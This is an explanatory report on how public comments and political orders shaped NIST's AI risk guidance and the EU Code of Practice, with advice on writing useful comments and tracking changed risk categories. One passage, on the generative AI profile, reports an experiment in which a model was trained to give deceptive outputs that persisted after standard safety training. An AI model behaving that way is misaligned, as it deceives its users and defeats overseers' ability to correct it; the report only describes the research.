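A request deserves more weight when groups with opposing interests make it. Ee and colleagues, who wanted more outside scrutiny of AI companies, and OpenAI, one of those companies, both recommended a control group. A claim needs more evidence if the only people making it are those who would benefit from it. For example, SIIA said that some recommendations would be extremely difficult for any developer to follow, but gave no figures for staff time or money.

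### Who replied and who didn't

NIST lists 242 replies to the RFI. Judging by the names, about 160 came from organisations, about 70 from named individuals and 13 from anonymous ones. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI replied, as did more than 15 trade associations. A large company can therefore comment both in its own name and through one or more associations.

Groups concerned with social harms also replied, including the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and the human rights groups Access Now and WITNESS. Twenty US states sent a joint reply. No election office is listed under its own name, and few names, GENIA Latinoamerica among them, suggest a base outside North America and Europe.

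The list is only rough evidence of who was missing. A women's shelter may have contributed through a national organisation, and one careful letter can influence an agency more than 20 careless ones. Still, few respondents seem to have been people who would notice a wrong registration deadline or recognise a veiled threat.

The timetable probably made it harder for small organisations to reply. NIST announced the RFI six days before Christmas and gave people about six weeks. Around 170 of the 242 replies are dated the last day, so even organisations with policy staff needed most of the time. A charity with three employees may not have heard about the RFI until it had closed. Late replies were still worth sending, because NIST published a dozen of them despite warning that it might not consider them.

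Small groups can also sign a joint letter, like the one on benchmarks that EPIC and its partners sent NIST in 2026. A tenants' organisation could add a case from its own work to such a letter without mastering the rest of the subject.

### How to write a useful reply

NIST's drafts on attacks against AI systems and on uplift are still open for comment. Agency staff may have to sort hundreds of letters by topic, so a reply should follow the agency's order. CSET's *Comment on NIST RFI Related to the Executive Order Concerning Artificial Intelligence* uses six topics from the RFI as its headings. Ee and colleagues went further and matched many of their recommendations to numbered parts of NIST's framework.

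The most useful replies to a draft quote the passage they object to and propose new wording. In an appendix, Schuett and colleagues put the current text, their suggested text and their reasons side by side, so an official could accept a change by copying it. One of their suggested sentences contains an error that would have reversed the rule if NIST had copied it. They ask for more work from developers of the most capable models, but describe those models as trained with "less than" 10²⁶ operations when they clearly meant more than 10²⁶.

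Evidence should address the exact point in dispute. The Johns Hopkins specialists wanted NIST to say that its guidance covers some biological models, so they went through the official definition of a dual-use foundation model phrase by phrase. They cited ESM3, a protein model whose largest version has 98 billion parameters, to show that a biological model can meet the requirement of tens of billions. They also admitted that no public study had measured how much such models add to the risk of misuse. An official who checks the letter will find that limitation anyway, and is more likely to trust a respondent who has already mentioned it.

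Respondents often leave out the cost. OpenAI told NIST that good studies with human participants are expensive and that the agency should take this into account, but did not say how much its own study cost. A figure would have helped NIST decide whether a company with 20 employees could afford such a study. A respondent without an exact figure can give an estimate and explain how they reached it.

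Offering a smaller alternative also helps, because an agency that can't accept the larger change may still make the smaller one. The Johns Hopkins specialists asked NIST either to include accidents in its guidance or to state in the title that the guidance covers only deliberate misuse and address accidents in a separate document.

NIST publishes the replies, so they should not contain anything that could identify a victim or help an abuser. Someone who fears retaliation can reply anonymously, as 13 people did in 2024, or ask a larger organisation to include their experience.

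### A weak comment rewritten

Suppose an organisation that trains women to stand for local office had replied to the first draft of NIST AI 800-1. It might have written:

> AI is being used to abuse women in politics. NIST must take this seriously and require companies to consult those affected.

Few people at NIST would disagree, but none of them could tell which page to change. NIST also can't require anything in voluntary guidance. A stronger version could read as follows (the interviews and costs are invented):

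> In Practice 1.1, on page 5, NIST tells developers to identify "a threat actor or actors who might use them to cause harm", but not the people harmed. We suggest adding: "Each threat profile should also name the people who would suffer the harm, including people who never use the model. For abuse aimed at individuals, the developer should ask at least two people with relevant experience what they would fear most." We interviewed 40 women who have stood for local office, and 26 feared threats to visit their homes more than fake pictures. A developer that tests only for pictures would miss what worried most of them. All 40 came through our own training, so they may not be typical of women candidates. Two interviews take about four hours of staff time, including preparation, and we would pay each person $100. A developer with 15 such profiles would spend about 60 hours and $3,000. If NIST considers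 this too much for small companies, it could keep the first sentence of our addition and make the interviews optional.

An official can now find the passage, copy the new sentences and check the arithmetic. The organisation has used knowledge an AI company is unlikely to have, and its request is small enough for the official to accept without redesigning the document. A critic could say 40 interviews are too few, or that the most frightening abuse isn't always the most likely. Those objections concern the proposal itself, and the organisation could answer the first by interviewing candidates from outside its own courses.

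## Checking what changed: comments, redrafts and political orders

Suppose a later draft of NIST AI 800-1 told developers to name the people who would suffer each harm. The organisation that trains women to stand for local office had asked for this, and might claim a success even if its letter had not caused the change. Other groups may also have asked for it, NIST's staff may have planned it before any letter arrived, or the White House may have ordered it.

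### Tracing a change to its cause

A careful reader can work through six steps:

1. Save every version. NIST still hosts the April 2024 draft of its generative AI profile, marked as withdrawn, but agencies often rewrite web pages without keeping the old text.
2. Compare the definitions as well as the headings, because a risk can keep its name and lose half its content.
3. Match each change to requests that people made before it.
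4. Look for a reason that the agency itself gave.
5. List other possible causes, such as a court ruling, a new study or an instruction from above.
6. Count the requests that led to nothing. A group that made 20 requests and mentions only the three that succeeded gives a flattering picture of its influence.

The evidence for a commenter's influence can be strong or almost worthless:

| What the reader finds | What it supports |
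|---|---|
| The agency names the commenter and accepts the argument | Strong evidence of influence |
| An unusual phrase or figure from one comment appears in the new text | Good evidence, unless both came from an older document |
| The text moves in a direction that many commenters wanted | Some evidence that the comments mattered together, but little about any one of them |
| The change came after the comment | Almost nothing |

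Agencies also change passages that nobody complained about. Suppose a draft has 100 passages and commenters ask for changes to 40 of them. The agency changes 20 of those 40 (50%), but also 24 of the other 60 (40%). If it had changed the first group at the same 40% rate, it would have changed 16 passages, so the comments may explain only about four of the 20 changes. This estimate is rough because commenters tend to pick the weakest passages, which the staff might have rewritten anyway.

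### NIST's generative AI profile, April to July 2024

NIST released the draft of AI 600-1 on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. It published the final text on 26 July, the 270-day deadline set by Biden's order. NIST had less than eight weeks after comments closed to finish reading them and complete the document.

Both versions list twelve risks, but several of them changed:

| April draft | July final | Change in content |
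|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities | Now includes help with designing weapons |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Gained hateful and stereotyping material |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Lost hateful material and gained an explicit reference to discrimination |
| Human-AI Configuration | Human-AI Configuration | Lost misaligned goals, deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and misuse by people |

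Bias moved from eleventh place to sixth only because both lists are alphabetical and its name now begins with H.

The largest cut is in the only row whose name stayed the same. In the draft, NIST cited an experiment in which researchers taught a model to give deceptive outputs, and it kept giving them after the researchers applied standard safety techniques. The final description of human-AI configuration omits this and deals mainly with people who trust AI too much or too little. NIST also added its rule about leaving out speculative risks, which might explain the cut, although the rule didn't clearly require NIST to remove an experiment that had already taken place.

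The cut probably explains why NIST's footnote grouping the risks by cause places human-AI configuration under misuse. That made sense in April, when the definition included abuse by people. The footnote also still uses the old name "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations". NIST seems to have written the grouping for the draft's definitions and not updated it.

In its April draft, NIST objected in its own name to the word "hallucination" because it makes software sound human. Another footnote in the final text attributes this objection to "some commenters", so someone who read only that version might think it first came from comments on the draft. Commenters may have raised it earlier, in reply to the RFI, but comparing the two versions can't show whether they did.

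OpenAI's uplift study on biological threats is a similar case. OpenAI described the study in its February 2024 reply to the RFI. The final version's passage on CBRN links to the study, but the draft's did not. NIST may have learned of the study from the reply, but OpenAI had also published it, so NIST could have found it independently.

NIST also shortened the suggested actions from 52 pages in the draft to 35 in the final version. Under one heading about continual improvement, it reduced nine actions to three. NIST had asked commenters in the April draft whether it should combine or condense actions, so the staff were considering this before they received any replies.

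One of the shortened parts covers communicating incidents to those involved, "including affected communities". The April draft marked its heading as "foundational", NIST's term for the minimum that an organisation should do, but the final version does not. The final version also drops an action on regularly sharing the number and severity of incidents, and adds one on reporting incidents where the law requires it. A company that followed the final text could therefore meet its legal duties and share less with the public than the draft had recommended.

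The red-teaming advice in the appendix hardly changed. Both versions describe the same four arrangements: testing by the public, by experts, by both together, and by people working with AI. In both versions, NIST recommends teams with varied backgrounds and knowledge of the setting where people will use the system. The main addition is an opening sentence that describes red-teaming as "an evolving practice" that includes finding out how bad outcomes could occur and stress-testing safeguards. This brings the advice slightly closer to threat modelling.

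The new sentence ends with an unmatched closing quotation mark, so NIST probably copied some of the wording from another document, though we can't tell which one from the mark alone. Neither appendix specifies how many attempts a red team should make or what it should publish, although NIST had asked about documentation in the RFI.

### What became of the four harms in the request for information

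None of the four social harms from the RFI became a heading in either version, but the text beneath the headings changed, and gender-based violence gained the most coverage. The draft described intimate images made without consent and mentioned a famous entertainer whose fake pictures had attracted hundreds of millions of views. In the final version, NIST dropped that example and added points about women, sexual minorities and mental health, as well as the emotional harm and physical danger that deepfake images can cause.

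On democratic processes, NIST added a sentence about fraudulent content that impersonates people. That sentence would cover a forged call from a candidate, but neither version mentions elections in its definitions of the twelve risks.

Repression received the weakest coverage of these harms. The draft came closest when it warned that a model might infer someone's political leanings from scattered information. In the final version, NIST replaced that warning with a footnote that lists political opinions as an example of sensitive data. Neither version's definitions mention governments that use AI to silence people.

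Both appendices include human rights in their definition of an AI incident. The final wording adds fundamental rights and psychological harm, and aligns the definition with the OECD's. According to a January 2025 copy of NIST's framework page, the State Department had also released a risk management profile on AI and human rights, which a comparison of the two drafts of AI 600-1 would not reveal.

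Overall, NIST gave more attention to the victims of fake images and almost none to repression. The timing doesn't show why. Groups concerned with sexual violence had replied to the RFI before the April draft, but that draft lacked the new sentence on women. The sentence could have come from their earlier letters, a comment on the draft, or a staff member who noticed the gap.

### NIST's misuse guidance, July 2024 to January 2025

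NIST made the changes to AI 800-1 easier to check by publishing its own list of them. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST thanks more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society for their comments on the first draft, but doesn't say whose comments led to which changes.

| Change that NIST lists | Who had asked for something similar | Another possible cause |
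|---|---|---|
| Appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse | RAND wanted more specific threat profiles, and Johns Hopkins wanted more on biology | A presidential memorandum of October 2024 |
| An appendix on ways to measure misuse risk | SIIA and MIRI had both called measurement immature | The same memorandum |
| More emphasis on marginal risk | AI Alliance, Princeton CITP and Stanford's scholars | NIST had already used the idea and calls this a further clarification |
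| Advice that suits open models | AI Alliance and Stanford's scholars | The institute says it already supported open models |
| Advice for others in the supply chain | SIIA | NIST's main framework already covered them |

President Biden issued the memorandum on 24 October 2024, after the comment period and before the second draft. NIST cites the memorandum's instruction to publish guidance on how to test, evaluate and manage risks from dual-use foundation models. NIST might therefore have written the appendices even if no commenter had asked for them. The comments may still have affected their contents, for example by persuading NIST to describe several kinds of attacker.

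The AI Alliance writes that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". The second draft does contain several things the Alliance had asked for, but organisations with different interests had made some of the same requests, and the Alliance doesn't say in its short notice how many of its recommendations NIST ignored. There is good evidence that commenters collectively influenced the text, because NIST says they did, but only weak evidence that the Alliance itself made the difference.

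Other requests partly succeeded. NIST did not adopt the "aspirational" label SIIA wanted, but it concedes in a footnote to the second draft that developers may be unable to fully achieve some objectives with current science, and that the practices may only help them make progress. This answers much of SIIA's concern. However, MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had praised the first draft for drawing attention to how difficult measurement is, so NIST had acknowledged part of the problem from the start.

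In its comment on the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommended restructuring the seven objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The second draft includes a diagram arranging its seven objectives around the life cycle. This is consistent with the IAPS recommendation, but developers commonly think in such stages, and others could have suggested the same change.

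NIST's clearest refusals were about scope. MIRI and the Johns Hopkins specialists asked for guidance on accidents, but NIST excludes accidental harms in a footnote. NIST also kept the title that Johns Hopkins wanted it to clarify, although the second draft's introduction specifies deliberate misuse. Bias remained outside the guidance too. NIST refers readers to its main framework and generative AI profile for other risks, so a developer who wants to cover both misuse and discrimination has to combine several documents.

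NIST's AI 800-1 guidance still appears to be a draft. Comments on the second version closed on 15 March 2025. A March 2026 update to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, describes the guidance as an active initiative as of August 2025. This is weak evidence of its current status, because the source is a news site and the information was already seven months old when the update appeared. NIST has meanwhile started narrower documents, including the November 2026 draft on uplift. A company that cites AI 800-1 should therefore give the draft's date and avoid calling it a NIST standard.

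A search for a final version should cover several names. The US AI Safety Institute, which wrote both drafts, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST used the abbreviation CAISSI when it announced the uplift draft.

### Three drafts of the EU Code

The EU Code caused a sharper dispute, about which risks every signatory would have to assess. Independent experts wrote the Code for the European Commission and published three drafts before the final version.

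| Version | Discrimination | Democracy | Other fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Compulsory, if large-scale | Compulsory as part of persuasion and manipulation | Mostly optional |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Compulsory, if large-scale | Compulsory as part of manipulation | Mostly optional |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Partly compulsory, through manipulation | Optional |
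| Final Code, July 2025 | Signatories must consider it, but need a full assessment only if they judge the risk systemic | Partly compulsory, through manipulation; otherwise as for discrimination | As for discrimination |

The third draft caused the most anger. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They objected that the draft let companies choose whether to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and argued that a code should not narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed. CDT's European office also criticised the change. A company has little reason to volunteer for an assessment that might show its model discriminates.

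The case for the shorter list rests on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Older and simpler systems can also discriminate against job applicants. The harm depends heavily on how the employer uses the system, and other parts of the Act deal with AI in recruitment. Assessing discrimination in the general-purpose model might therefore duplicate that work and still miss how employers use it.

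However, the same definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so the objectors could reasonably say that companies were meant to examine them. The two sides were relying on different halves of one sentence. The requirement about advanced capabilities is a good reason to exclude some cases of discrimination, but not to assume that a powerful model can't create new ones. For example, a model that conducts millions of job interviews for thousands of employers could reject the same people everywhere.

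The final Code did not return discrimination to the compulsory list, but signatories must still consider it. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives worse career advice to people with foreign names. The first draft would have required the developer to assess discrimination whatever it expected to find. Under the final Code, it can stop after considering the problem if it concludes that the risk is not systemic.

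The stronger wording came after the objections and partly met them, though the objectors did not get their main demand. It is plausible that they influenced the change, particularly because they had helped write the law. But technology companies, governments and other civil society groups were lobbying the same experts, so the order of the drafts doesn't show which group had the most influence.

### The instruction to delete three subjects

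On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommended policies. One is for the Department of Commerce to have NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to climate change.

The cause is much easier to trace here than with public comments, because the White House named the subjects before any revision and gave its reasons in the same document. It argued that AI will shape how people learn, work and follow the news, so government policy must not interfere with free speech. It also wanted the AI systems the government buys to reflect truth instead of "social engineering agendas". An executive order signed the same day set rules for language models that federal agencies buy. Its example of the problem was a model that had changed the race or sex of historical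 figures when asked for pictures of them.

Critics replied that the harm remains even if the word is removed. A company still needs to know whether its system gives worse results to women or to people who speak Spanish, and calling such a test ideological may discourage staff from running it. Companies that sell to the government might also drop tests that no rule forbids, because they don't want to lose a contract.

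The administration's free-speech argument is strongest for misinformation, where officials could abuse the power to decide what is false, although a wrong polling date raises no such problem. The argument is weaker for DEI, which can mean a hiring policy, a political programme or a check that a product works for everyone. It hardly applies to climate change, because recording how much electricity a model uses doesn't restrict what anyone can say.

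The effect would also depend on how literally NIST followed the instruction, as the generative AI profile illustrates, although the White House named only the main framework:

- **Misinformation.** NIST uses this word for false content that people produce or spread without meaning to deceive, and "disinformation" for deliberate deception. Deleting only the first word would leave election forgeries in the profile. The county chatbot's wrong deadline would lose one label but would still count as confabulation.
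- **Diversity.** The profile lists workforce diversity among its governance tools and recommends demographically diverse red teams. Removing the second passage would weaken the testing advice.
- **Climate change.** The description of environmental impacts covers energy and carbon emissions but doesn't use the phrase "climate change". A simple word search would leave it untouched, while a broader reading of the instruction could remove the whole risk.

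The same plan also gave NIST new work. NIST's November 2026 bulletin about its workshop on AI incidents links to the plan as the federal directive behind the report. Better incident records could help people harmed by AI systems, including through discrimination or false information. A political order can therefore remove a harm from a list and still improve the evidence about it, as long as the record keepers accept reports of it.

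On 9 December 2026 NIST announced a draft of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to version 1.0. The draft is open for public comment.

### When an official category disappears

When a heading disappears from an official list, an organisation that has built its testing around that list should first check which legal duties remain. NIST's framework is voluntary, so deleting a word from it doesn't repeal a law. In the United States, lenders still may not discriminate under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the Take It Down Act still covers intimate images. Some counties must provide election information in Spanish or another language under the Voting Rights Act. If the county with the chatbot is one of them, then whatever NIST writes about diversity, the county needs to know whether the Spanish answers are right.

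Some laws and contracts refer to NIST's framework by name. The organisation should find out whether each one refers to a particular version or the latest, because a deletion may change its duties only if the reference is to the latest version. It should also distinguish a change in the law from a change in enforcement. If a government agency stops bringing a type of case, victims may still be able to sue, and a later government may start enforcing the law again. A company that operates abroad also has to check the rules there.

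The organisation should then decide whether to keep the heading on its own list. The deletion gives it no information about how often the harm occurs. Better reasons to drop a heading are that the system no longer has the relevant feature, or that another entry already covers the harm. Whatever it decides, it should write down the reason, so that a new manager or an outside investigator can follow it later. The county could keep a record like this:

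| Item | County's entry |
|---|---|
| Official category | Information integrity, which includes misinformation, in NIST's 2024 generative AI profile |
| County's own heading | False voting instructions |
| What happened | In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its main framework |
| Legal duties | The county's lawyer lists the election and language laws that apply, with the date of the check |
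| Evidence of harm | Wrong deadlines found in tests, and complaints from voters |
| Decision | Keep the heading and test before each registration deadline |
| Reason | A voter who gets a wrong date can lose the vote |
| Person responsible and next review | The deputy election clerk, in six months or when the law changes |

A specific heading such as "false voting instructions" is also less likely to start a political argument than "misinformation", because staff with different politics can agree that the registration deadline is a matter of fact. But the county should not choose a milder name that hides what it is testing. If it renamed "discrimination against Spanish speakers" as "language quality", a reader of the results might not realise that some voters were getting worse service.

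Finally, the organisation should keep a table that links its old headings to the new ones. Suppose a company recorded 12 incidents in 2024 under the draft's combined heading of toxicity, bias and homogenisation. In 2025 it adopts the final list and records seven incidents of hateful content and five of bias. A chart that follows only the bias heading would show a fall from 12 to five, although the company still had 12 incidents of the same kinds. For a fair comparison, it could relabel the 2024 incidents under the new headings or add the 2025 counts for hateful content and bias.
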